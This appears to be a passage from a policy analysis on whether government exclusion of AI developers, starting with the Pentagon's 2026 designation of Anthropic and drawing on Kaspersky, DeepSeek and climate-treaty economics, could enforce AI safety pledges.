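Anthropic had more at stake, but government work was still a small part of its business. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's sales times twelve) was about $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News, and $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, that would have been $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the May figure. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the prospectus for the company's stock market listing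 put contracts with government agencies at less than 1% of annual revenue.

Anthropic may have cared more about future government sales than current ones. Its annual recurring revenue from the public sector quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and it expected that revenue to reach several billion dollars within five years. A developer expecting such growth could reasonably make concessions to keep a customer that pays it little today.

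### What Anthropic told the court

When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its executives estimated the damage in sworn declarations. The table groups their main claims by type of customer, using figures from Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation*.

| Customers | Claimed loss | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Forecast, partly about contracts that Anthropic only expected to win |
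| Defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50–100% of the revenue they bring in | Forecast |
| A partner supplying the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected future sales | The partner had already switched to a rival model |
| Financial companies | Disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million, a paused $15 million contract, and another cut from $10 million to $5 million | Events that had already happened, though some could be reversed |
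| All customers | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue | Estimate that depended on how broadly customers read the government's orders |

The claims about particular deals are the most convincing. They total roughly $300 million, less than 1% of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic took in between January and September. The estimate of billions is much less certain. To get the injunction it wanted, Anthropic had to show serious harm that money could not later repair, so its executives had good reason to stress the worst case. Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake* reports that at a hearing the next day, the company's lawyer gave a range that started at hundreds of millions.

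### Contractors and the cloud companies

The worst case for Anthropic was still plausible in early March, because Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced in a post that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, which both work for the Pentagon, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. If Hegseth had enforced the ban and both companies had complied, Anthropic would have lost its route to nearly half its revenue, including sales to hospitals and banks with no connection to the military. Anthropic also depends on both companies for computing power.

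None of this happened, and the cloud companies' share of Anthropic's sales was almost unchanged at 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's post on 26 March, four weeks after he published it, and the designation that remained in force covers only work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic has probably lost a good deal of that work. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for its losses from contractors since the injunction, so the forecast of 50–100% is hard to check.

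### Private customers

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing to work with it. One financial technology company halved its contract and blamed the dispute with the government. A pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months. The two supply chain laws did not require either change, unless they are read so broadly that they also bind the rest of the economy.

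Companies that sell nothing to the Pentagon can still have reason to avoid an excluded developer's model. Suppose an insurer wants to build its claims system on Claude, which would take a year. The insurer might later bid for military health insurance, and would then have to keep Claude out of that work. It would lose little by choosing another model at the start if the two perform about equally well, so even a small risk of facing this restriction could decide the purchase.

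In October, Anthropic was still warning investors in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the lost deals, since a prospectus has to include risks that may never materialise.

The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers. Claude passed ChatGPT in Apple's iPhone App Store for the first time after the break with the Pentagon, according to The News International's *Anthropic seeks legal pause on Pentagon supply-chain risk decision*. Some people may have downloaded it because they admired the company's refusal, and others probably because they had just seen it in the news. A developer excluded for skipping safety tests could expect less sympathy, so exclusion might damage its reputation more.

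### Why Anthropic's growth doesn't settle the question

Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, when the government declared the company a danger to national security. That growth does not rule out harm from the designation.

The designation's cost is hard to measure because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it. If the designation had cost the company $3 billion by the end of September, the company would have earned about $36 billion without it instead of $33 billion. Both figures are many times what it earned in the same months of 2025, and no outsider could have predicted either closely enough to notice the difference.

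There is no good company to compare Anthropic with when estimating what exclusion cost it. OpenAI sells similar products, but it signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so the dispute may have helped it. If a customer switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, a comparison of the two would count that customer twice, as Anthropic's loss and as OpenAI's gain.

The injunction makes the May figure even less informative. By then customers had known for weeks that a judge had suspended the broadest measures, so the figure mostly reflects a narrow exclusion. It doesn't measure what would have happened if Hegseth's original threat had stood for four more months.

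Anthropic was also short of computing capacity in the spring, according to Particle News. A company with more demand than it can serve can replace a lost customer with one who was waiting, so the same designation might have cost Anthropic much more in a year of weak demand.

The slower growth that followed doesn't prove harm. The table's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, except for the first-quarter figures and growth rates, which are calculated from them.

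| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation only on 25 September, too late to affect the third quarter much. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, unpopular recent models and customers' concerns about data retention, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. The cause is harder to identify because the Commerce Department separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department relented.

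The figures show that the exclusion, in the limited form that survived the injunction, did not come close to stopping Anthropic's growth, and a developer weighing a similar threat would notice that.

### Kaspersky's American sales

Kaspersky's exclusion has lasted much longer and gives a better idea of how much reputation matters. The electronics chain Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's antivirus software in September 2017, just before the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove it. Office Depot stopped selling it days after the order. The order applied only to federal agencies, so neither chain was required to drop the software.

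The company reported that its North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and 25% in 2018. It therefore lost far more from private buyers than the $54,000 its federal licences were worth. Its worldwide revenue still rose in both years, reaching $726 million in 2018.

Press coverage also contributed. In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian spies had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on a contractor's home computer. That gave shoppers a reason to choose another product even if the government had done nothing. But the formal exclusion probably made the suspicion more credible, and it gave retailers an easy justification for dropping the software.

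After the Commerce Department's 2024 sales ban, Kaspersky closed its American business, which by then employed fewer than 50 people. Its worldwide revenue still grew that year, to $822 million, but the company had lost much of the American market before the full ban.

Suspicion also seems to hurt security companies more than most. People who buy antivirus software need to trust its maker, and they can get much the same protection from dozens of competitors. A developer with the best coding model could expect its customers to tolerate more suspicion.

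### DeepSeek's users

DeepSeek lost many of its early users, but it is hard to attribute the loss to the restrictions. In South Korea, app trackers estimated that about 190,000 people used it on 28 January 2025. By early February, the number of daily users had fallen to about 75,000, although anyone could still download the app until 15 February. News reports about privacy may have put some people off. Others had probably tried a famous new chatbot once and gone back to ChatGPT.

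Nobody in China restricted the DeepSeek app, but its monthly users there fell from about 194 million in March 2025 to 145 million that September, according to the research firm QuestMobile. ByteDance's Doubao had overtaken it by then. DeepSeek lost about a quarter of its Chinese users to competition and fading novelty alone. An analyst who saw the same fall in Australia might easily have attributed it to the device ban.

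DeepSeek's remaining users are mostly in places where Western bans matter little. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, with much lower shares in North America and Europe. American chatbots are officially unavailable in all three countries. Western governments can't take these users away from DeepSeek and have no obvious way to persuade the Chinese, Belarusian or Russian governments to do so.

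DeepSeek also earned little from its users. In March 2025 it published a calculation that it would make $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, if it charged the full price of R1 for everything its servers produced, including answers it gave away. It added that its real revenue was much lower. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $205 million a day.

In 2025, DeepSeek had very little revenue to lose, so threatening its sales would have given a government little leverage over its behaviour. Its revenue has probably grown since, and its new outside investors may want it to grow further.

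### Why free weights make the leakage large

Many American cloud companies have installed R1's weights on their own servers and charge customers to use them. Suppose a law firm pays one of them $10,000 a month to have R1 sort documents. DeepSeek receives none of that, because R1's licence requires no fee. If the government made the law firm stop, the cloud company would lose that revenue and DeepSeek would lose nothing.

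A ban on DeepSeek's own service could lose DeepSeek some paying customers, but they could keep using the same model through an American host. If they did, the ban would still reduce the company's income but do little to stop people from using its models. A government that wants to protect data might even welcome the switch.

The device bans seem to have done little to discourage developers from using Chinese models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, studied its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Chinese open-weight models had risen from 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. That same year, Taiwan, Australia and several American states told their officials not to use DeepSeek.

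OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. They can switch models by changing a line of code, and many choose the cheapest one that works. A bank that signs a three-year contract would be more careful. Still, House committees investigating the subject in 2026 also found that American businesses widely use Chinese models.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights appeal to governments because no vendor can take them back. Grogan has in mind a military that doesn't want to depend on a company like Anthropic. Open weights also make it harder for a government to take a model away from people who have already downloaded it.

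DeepSeek may have goals other than revenue, such as attracting talented researchers or making its methods a standard. Exclusion could set back those goals if American engineers stopped building on its models, but there is no sign of this in the OpenRouter figures.

### Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

The best measurements of how people get around a block come from Italy, where a 2023 order from the privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable for about four weeks from 31 March.

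In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's sudden order as an experiment. They collected the hourly activity of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared Italians with users in other European countries. The two groups had behaved very similarly on the working days before the order, so if only the Italians then fell behind, the block was the likely reason.

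The main measure of output was whether a programmer published a *release*, a finished version of a program. By this measure, Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. There was no difference over the weekend in between, perhaps because people working at home could get round the block more easily.

Internet data show that Italians searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. Output therefore probably recovered because people regained access to ChatGPT, although some may have learned to work without it.

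The 50% figure should be treated with caution because few programmers publish a release on any given day, so a small change in behaviour can produce a large percentage change. The same economists later studied more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian productivity fell 8.7% in the first week and found that searches for VPNs returned to normal once the block ended.

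All three studies cannot easily identify who bypassed the block. A programmer in Milan with a VPN is counted as someone without ChatGPT, which makes the block look less disruptive than it was for people who lost access. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore suggest treating their later estimates as a lower bound. They also point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so people probably bypass a block less often at work than at home.

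None of the studies measured what OpenAI lost, but the company satisfied the Italian regulator within a month, even though determined Italians could still reach its service. So a block that some users evade can still work against a company that wants to operate legally in a country, especially one that fears neighbouring regulators will follow.

### What the buyers pay

The Italian programmers lost working time because of a decision meant to make OpenAI change its behaviour. Other exclusions have cost customers much more, and the American effort to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment is the most expensive example. Small telephone companies, many of them rural, had built their networks with this equipment because it was cheap. Under a 2019 law separate from the purchasing ban in Section 889, Congress promised to reimburse them for replacing it.

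Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, but the approved claims came to about $4.98 billion. Some companies began removing equipment without knowing whether the government would pay the rest, and Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion only in December 2024. Huawei sold little in the United States by then, so the replacement cost the company far less than it cost American taxpayers. Export rules that cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips hurt it much more. Its worldwide revenue fell by nearly 29% in 2021.

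Replacing an AI model is cheaper than replacing a radio mast because it requires no work on physical equipment. But a contractor that removes Claude from a program for planning aircraft repairs has to adapt the program to another model, test whether it still catches the same faults and perhaps get the revised program approved again. Microsoft warned Judge Lin that military suppliers would face significant costs of this kind, and that some might find no adequate substitute.

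Microsoft has a stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was not a neutral source, but the Pentagon's own timetable supports its claim. Officials gave themselves up to six months to stop using Claude, and after more than three months they still had up to a third of their AI work left to move.

Exclusion disrupts the buyer least when the buyer barely uses the product, as with DeepSeek's app in Australian departments. But in such cases the developer probably wasn't earning much from those buyers. To threaten a developer with a serious loss of sales, a government usually has to accept that some of its own agencies and contractors will lose a product they rely on.

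## When excluding outsiders holds an agreement together

Penalizing a developer for staying out of the pledge works only if the developer would lose more from the penalty than it saves by not joining. Whether a government can impose a penalty that large depends partly on how many of the developer's competitors have joined. Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties since the 1990s, and a few researchers have applied their ideas to AI.

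### Why voluntary agreements lose members

If four of five leading developers test their models thoroughly, the fifth benefits without testing anything. Serious accidents become less likely, the public trusts AI more, and the fifth developer can release its models before the others. Economists call this *free-riding*. Each of the five can reason the same way, so a testing pledge that would benefit them all may end up with few members.

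Countries face a similar temptation with pollution, and no world government can force them to join a treaty or stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore studies *self-enforcing* agreements, which are roughly those that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

He used two models. In the first, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders depend on one another. In the second, countries repeatedly decide whether to cooperate and can punish one that cheats, but only with punishments they would still want to carry out when the time came. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

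The condition on punishments rules out the most obvious threat. Nine countries might warn a tenth that they will all start polluting again if it leaves. But once it has left, carrying out the threat would make their own air dirtier, so they would probably rather keep the agreement going among themselves. The tenth country can foresee this and leave.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows how much cooperation can be lost this way. In its simplest model, countries differ only in size, and each sets a carbon price that reflects the damage its emissions do at home. If there are ten equal countries, each suffers a tenth of the damage, so it sets a tenth of the price that would be best for the world. Two countries that cooperate take each other's damage into account and double their price. Groups larger than two or three break up, because each new member raises the price that all members must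 charge, which makes leaving more attractive. The ten countries end up in five pairs, each charging a fifth of the best price.

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, which helps a little. In this model of agreements, the stable group has two or three members no matter how many countries there are, but two out of five is a much larger share than two out of 200.

### Penalties from outside the agreement

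Nordhaus distinguishes two kinds of penalty. Members of a whaling treaty use an *internal penalty* if they respond to a cheat by hunting more whales themselves. Taxing the cheat's exports would be an *external penalty*, because trade has nothing to do with the number of whales. Losing government contracts would also be an external penalty for a developer, since the government would be using its power as a customer to influence how the developer tests its models.

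Barrett studied external penalties in a 1997 article on trade sanctions. In his model, countries trade with one another, and their governments decide how much to contribute to something that benefits every country. He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty had a *minimum participation clause*, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. When this works, every country joins and no country has to restrict trade. If international rules forbid the threat, countries contribute too little.

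Nordhaus tested a similar idea with data on output, emissions and trade for 15 regions. Members of his "Climate Club" agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. In his example of the United States, the carbon price is $25 a ton and all other high-income countries have joined.

| Tariff on non-members | US gain or loss if it joins | US gain or loss if it stays out | Better choice |
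|---|---|---|---|
| None | –$1.2 billion a year | +$7.0 billion a year | Stay out, by $8.2 billion |
| 4% | +$35.5 billion a year | –$8.6 billion a year | Join, by $44.1 billion |

Most of the change comes from a reward for members. As a member, the United States gains $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside, whereas it loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out. Even without that reward, it would lose less by joining than by staying out. Developers might respond to a similar reward, because those that sign could win the contracts that outsiders lose.

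Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or 3% brought in nearly all of them, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. But at $100 even a 10% tariff failed to bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff and few members were left to charge it.

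A very demanding safety pledge could fail the same way. If signing meant delaying every new model by a year, most developers might refuse and accept the loss of government business. Developers as a group could then do less testing than under a pledge that required a month's delay.

These results depend on generous assumptions. They assume that countries care only about their national income and make no payments to one another, that trade law permits the tariffs, and that outsiders don't retaliate. They also assume that small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so members have no reason to hesitate to use them. This last assumption is the hardest to apply to government purchasing, because an agency that excludes a good product usually makes its own work harder.

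Nordhaus also used the model to test the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no penalties for outsiders. He started with the rich countries that had originally accepted binding limits, and the group collapsed in every simulation. This fits what happened to the treaty, but it only weakly supports the theory, since the model already assumes that countries won't make sacrifices for one another.

### The Montreal Protocol

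The main real-world example of penalizing outsiders is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990, its members could not import those chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later restrictions covered exports to those countries and some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The treaty also had a minimum participation clause, which let it take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's supply of the chemicals. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

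The trade rules exempted countries that had not joined the treaty but could show that they met its limits. A similar exemption would let a developer avoid exclusion by running the required tests, even if it disliked the pledge or the government sponsoring it.

It is hard to tell how much of the treaty's success was due to the trade restrictions. Replacing the chemicals turned out to be fairly cheap, and DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. The US government estimated that the country would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, because the ozone layer protects people from skin cancer. Poor countries also received money to help them switch. With these advantages, the treaty might have attracted most countries without the threat of trade restrictions.

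The restrictions probably mattered more for countries that hesitated. A country outside the treaty could otherwise have built factories to supply everyone else with the banned chemicals, but the restrictions took away most of its potential customers. The restrictions don't explain why the United States and other early members wanted the treaty.

Nordhaus reports that Barrett's later review of environmental treaties found very few that made countries do much more than they would have done anyway, and that the successful ones included external penalties. But those penalties may have been enough because complying with the treaties was cheap. Safety testing that delays a valuable model by several months could cost a developer much more, relative to its income, than new refrigerants cost most countries.

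### Five developers

A small example with invented numbers shows how an outsider penalty can work for AI developers. The units could be tens of millions of dollars a year.

Five identical developers each decide whether to sign a pledge and keep it. Keeping the pledge costs a developer 10 and brings a benefit of 2, perhaps from having fewer accidents, so the net cost is 8. A developer that stays out loses 2.5 for each competitor that has signed, because with each additional approved supplier the government can exclude the outsider from more contracts.

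| Other developers that have signed | Penalty for staying out | Net cost of signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | Stay out |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8 | Stay out |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Stay out |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | Stay out |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | Sign |

There are two stable outcomes. If nobody has signed, the first developer to sign would give up 8 and avoid no penalty, so nobody signs. If all five have signed, a developer that left would save 8 but lose 10, so everyone stays. The *tipping point*, above which joining is the better choice, lies between three and four other signatories.

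Expectations therefore matter as much as the penalty. A developer should sign if it is sure the other four will. If it suspects that one will refuse, it expects a penalty of only 7.5 and should also refuse.

One determined outsider can break up the whole agreement. Suppose one of five developers earns so much by releasing models first that joining would have a net cost of 12. It stays out and accepts the penalty of 10. Each of the other four now has only three fellow signatories, so it would save 8 by leaving and lose 7.5. They leave too, although the penalty of 10 would have kept them in if the fifth developer's net cost had also been 8.

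Leakage has a similar effect. If the outsider escapes 30% of the penalty, for instance by selling its model through another company's product, the full penalty falls from 10 to 7, which is less than 8, so even complete membership is unstable. In this example the agreement can hold with leakage of up to 20%. A developer with freely available weights, such as DeepSeek, could escape much more of the penalty.

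Buyers may also punish the signatories, much as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its limits on military use. If hostile buyers cost each signatory 3, the net cost of signing rises from 8 to 11, which exceeds the penalty of 10, and the agreement fails again. The government could keep the agreement in place by raising the penalty on an outsider from 2.5 to 3 per signatory, for a total of 12.

The example assumes that the developers care only about money, know what the others have done and keep the pledge once they sign it. If officials can't tell whether a signatory is running its tests, a developer can sign to avoid the penalty, then skip the tests and save the 10.

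### Getting past the tipping point

A minimum participation clause could help the five developers reach full membership, but only if they prefer full membership to having no pledge. With the numbers so far, each is a net 8 worse off when all five sign than when none do, so they would do best to refuse together.

Suppose instead that each developer also gains 3 from every competitor's testing, because an accident at one company would bring all of them angry customers and stricter laws. This doesn't change the calculations above, since a developer receives these gains whether it signs or not. But with all five in the pledge, each gains 12 from the others and pays a net 8 itself, leaving it 4 better off than if nobody had signed.

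The pledge could then bind nobody until all five developers have signed. Under this rule, a developer loses nothing by signing early, because it is never bound to test alone. When four have signed, the fifth can bring the pledge into force and gain 4, or refuse and gain nothing.

The clause gets developers to join the pledge but does not keep them in it. Once the pledge is in force, a developer that left would save 8 and might still benefit if the other four continued testing. The penalty of 10 removes the incentive to leave, which is why Barrett's 1997 model needs both the clause and the sanctions.

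The drawback is that any of the five developers can block the pledge. Requiring only four signatures would avoid this, but each of the four would then gain slightly by leaving, as in the case of the determined outsider. The government would need a slightly larger penalty for the pledge to hold without the fifth developer.

### Is the government's business large enough?

The penalty also has to be large enough in dollars. In an example that again uses invented numbers, a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, gets 3% of it from the government, and loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales.

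- If only the government stops buying, the developer loses $600 million in sales and **$300 million** in profit each year.
- If government contractors must stop as well and the share at risk rises to 10%, it loses $2 billion in sales and **$1 billion** in profit.

Suppose the pledge makes the developer delay a new model by three months, and the developer loses a tenth of its sales over that period to competitors. It would lose $500 million in sales and $250 million in profit. A $300 million penalty would be just enough to make the developer accept one such delay a year, but not two. The $1 billion penalty would be enough for up to four.

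With 30% leakage, the smaller penalty falls to $210 million and no longer covers even one delay. The real share may also be lower than 3%, as it was for Anthropic. The real penalty could be larger because the test leaves out future sales and private customers who become nervous, but a government can't control either very well.

Government purchasing alone would therefore probably support only a pledge that is fairly cheap for developers to keep. To support a more expensive one, a government would have to involve contractors, persuade other governments to exclude the same developers, or restrict sales to the public.

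### Would the buyer go through with it?

A developer will ignore a threat of exclusion if it expects the government to back down. The threat is credible only if the government is willing to go without the best product when a developer outside the agreement makes it.

Suppose a tax agency uses an outsider's model to find fraud worth $400 million a year, and the best model from a signatory would find $350 million. Excluding the outsider costs the agency $50 million a year. If the outsider then uses the time it saved by skipping tests to release a better model, the cost might rise to $150 million. The agency therefore has the strongest reason to ask for a waiver when skipping the tests has helped the outsider most.

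A country that imposes a Nordhaus tariff collects money from the imports it taxes. Nordhaus notes that most economic sanctions instead hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets. An exclusion from government contracts is more like an ordinary sanction, as the Pentagon's slow phase-out of Claude suggests.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is also cautious about large threats. He argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases instead of one treaty covering everything. The equivalent for AI might be one agreement on testing whether models help with biological weapons and another on cyberattacks, so that a dispute over one would not end the other.

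Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a threat to stop trading with free riders altogether. In their model, two groups of countries differ in how much fuel they want and how much environmental damage they suffer. Depending on how different the groups are, the threat can be unnecessary, useless or harmful to cooperation. In some cases it would hold the agreement together if countries believed it, but they don't, because the members would be better off not carrying it out. Payments between members can sometimes make the threat credible by compensating those that the embargo would hurt most.

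A government could do something similar by paying an agency's costs of replacing an outsider's model. The tax agency would have less reason to ask for a waiver if another budget covered its $50 million. Several good signatories would help even more, because the second-best product would then usually be close to the best. This is another reason for the penalty in the five-developer example to grow with membership. With only one signatory, a government that excluded the other four developers would depend on a single supplier.

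### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed proposal to use market access for AI safety applies to countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates its developers to an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would still license and inspect the companies, partly to keep valuable technical secrets from international inspectors.

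Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Similarly, in civil aviation, the US regulator checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't.

A careful developer based in a country with no AI regulator would lose access to certified markets however well it tested its models. It would therefore have a reason to lobby its government for regulation, but until the government acted, the developer would gain nothing from further testing. A pledge for companies would reward the developer directly, although it would not stop a careless competitor nearby from selling elsewhere.

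Trager and colleagues also suggest a way to make exclusion more credible. To be certified, a country would have to write the import and export restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to trade with an outsider would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. Governments are normally tempted to let others bear the cost of punishing an outsider, and this rule would make that much harder.

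The authors warn that if a key country left, others might follow, and the scheme could collapse or fall back to a version in which enforcement is optional. The departure of a few large markets might be enough to start this. In the five-developer example, the same thing happens when one developer's departure makes leaving worthwhile for the rest.

The proposal assumes that the countries with advanced AI industries have begun to regulate them at home and that governments can agree on minimum standards. It also requires that most large markets take part and that officials can find out which AI was used to make an imported product. It acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to develop further. American contractors already struggle to trace DeepSeek's models through their own suppliers, and a customs officer would find it even harder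 to tell which model was used to help design an imported car.

The scheme does not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could support the scheme and still tell its armed forces to ignore the standard.

### A model in which outsiders go unpunished

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, reached a different conclusion about penalties. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize over many rounds. Working safely costs money each round, while working unsafely is faster by a factor *s* but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

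The best policy depends on *p*, the probability of that disaster for a developer that always works unsafely. The model has three zones, and the percentages below are for an unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one.

| Zone | Condition | With *s* = 1.5 | What happens without a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | *p* < 1 – 1/*s* | Below about 33% | Developers work unsafely, and earn more as a group by doing so |
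| Dilemma | Between the two limits | About 33% to 78% | Developers work unsafely, although they would earn more as a group by working safely |
| High risk | *p* > 1 – 1/(3*s*) | Above about 78% | Developers work safely without any rules |

Only the middle zone needs intervention. Punishing every unsafe developer could slow useful innovation in the low-risk zone, and early in a technology's life a regulator may not know which zone it is in.

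Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both developers in a pair accept it. If one then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that openly refuses to commit is not punished. In the simulations, refusing became the most common strategy when the risk was low. Throughout the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy was to commit, work safely with others that had committed, and punish those that broke their commitment.

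Outsiders still lose something in the dilemma zone, because the successful signatories work unsafely whenever their partner refuses to commit. In Nordhaus's terms, this is an internal penalty. It can work between two racing companies, but it would be dangerous in a safety pledge, because a single outsider could give every signatory a reason to stop testing.

The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses. In it, a careless developer that causes a disaster loses its prize, but no one else is hurt. If a real AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, most of the victims would have no connection with the company that built it. Counting their losses would shrink the zone in which it is best to leave outsiders alone, perhaps by a lot.

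The argument about ignorance is still a good one. An outsider penalty pushes every developer towards the same tests, which is harmful if the tests are useless or cover the wrong dangers. A government could reduce this risk by limiting the penalty to a few tests that most experts think are worth running.

A more recent model, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), adds rewards. A third party invites two firms to commit to adopting different technologies, and the one with the more profitable technology compensates the other. Joining has a fixed cost, and the third party can reward firms that keep the agreement or punish those that break it. As in the earlier model, the sanctions apply only to firms that joined and then broke the agreement, so the model does not cover cases where a large customer also punishes firms that never joined.

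### Proposals and models since 2025

Several recent proposals return to market access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of AI treaty proposals, compares the import ban in Trager and colleagues with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps systems that break its rules out of the EU market. The review also describes rewards for joining, such as a share in an international research laboratory. A reward could attract a developer that sells little to governments and so has little to lose from exclusion.

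*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for democracies to form a coalition and admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. Their combined purchasing power would make safety "a prerequisite for profit". The plan assumes that buyers can check compliance, partly by using cryptographic records of where a service comes from. Such records could show which developer made a model, but someone would still have to test whether it was safe. The paper also accepts that published weights have already put considerable potential for harm beyond anyone's control.

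*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious agreement, whose members would restrict frontier development and even some research. The agreement would begin with measures to build trust and transparency, then phase in the full restrictions. Members would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The paper lists countries outside the agreement among the main threats to its success. The restrictions would resemble a very high carbon price in Nordhaus's model, where few countries accept such a price even under heavy penalties. Governments might behave differently if they believed that superintelligence could kill their own citizens, because they would then gain much more from keeping the agreement.

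*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement between two states not to race is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe and if the first side to break it gains only a small advantage. A pledge among competing developers might likewise be more stable if the others could respond quickly when one left, because leaving would then bring little advantage. However, the paper models states that want to win a race, and a company may care more about next year's sales.

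*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enforcing an agreement requires that breaking it leave a party worse off than complying, so that careful developers have an advantage. It finds few concrete proposals for achieving this with major powers and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

Setting the standard too low can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the profits. If a regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the second company, and it is below the level the two would have reached anyway, the first company may invest less and leave the product barely compliant. But minimums slightly above that level for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to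 do its part. The proof assumes that costs take a particular form and that neither company takes all the profit.

A purchasing rule could have this problem if it applied only to the contractor that sells the finished product. A software firm that adapts a general model for hospitals would have to pass the government's test, and the model's developer might leave more of the safety work to that firm, which understands the model less well and can't retrain it from scratch.

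## Whether exclusion could be tied to safety pledges

No government appears to have excluded an AI developer for not signing a safety pledge. The table lists the main exclusions and the pledges each developer had signed at the time. "Seoul" means the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, and "China's" means a set of commitments Chinese companies made in December 2024.

| Developer and measure | Trigger | Pledges signed by then | Exit route | Would signing Seoul have helped? |
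|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy's order, January 2025 | Breaches of privacy law | China's | None stated | No |
| DeepSeek, South Korea's suspension, February 2025 | Handling of personal data | China's | The regulator's list of corrections | No, the corrections concerned data |
| DeepSeek, device bans in Taiwan, Australia and US states, 2025 | Exposure to the Chinese government | China's | None stated | No |
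| DeepSeek, US civilian order, July 2026 | The same, plus technical flaws | China's | Annual review without set conditions | Probably not |
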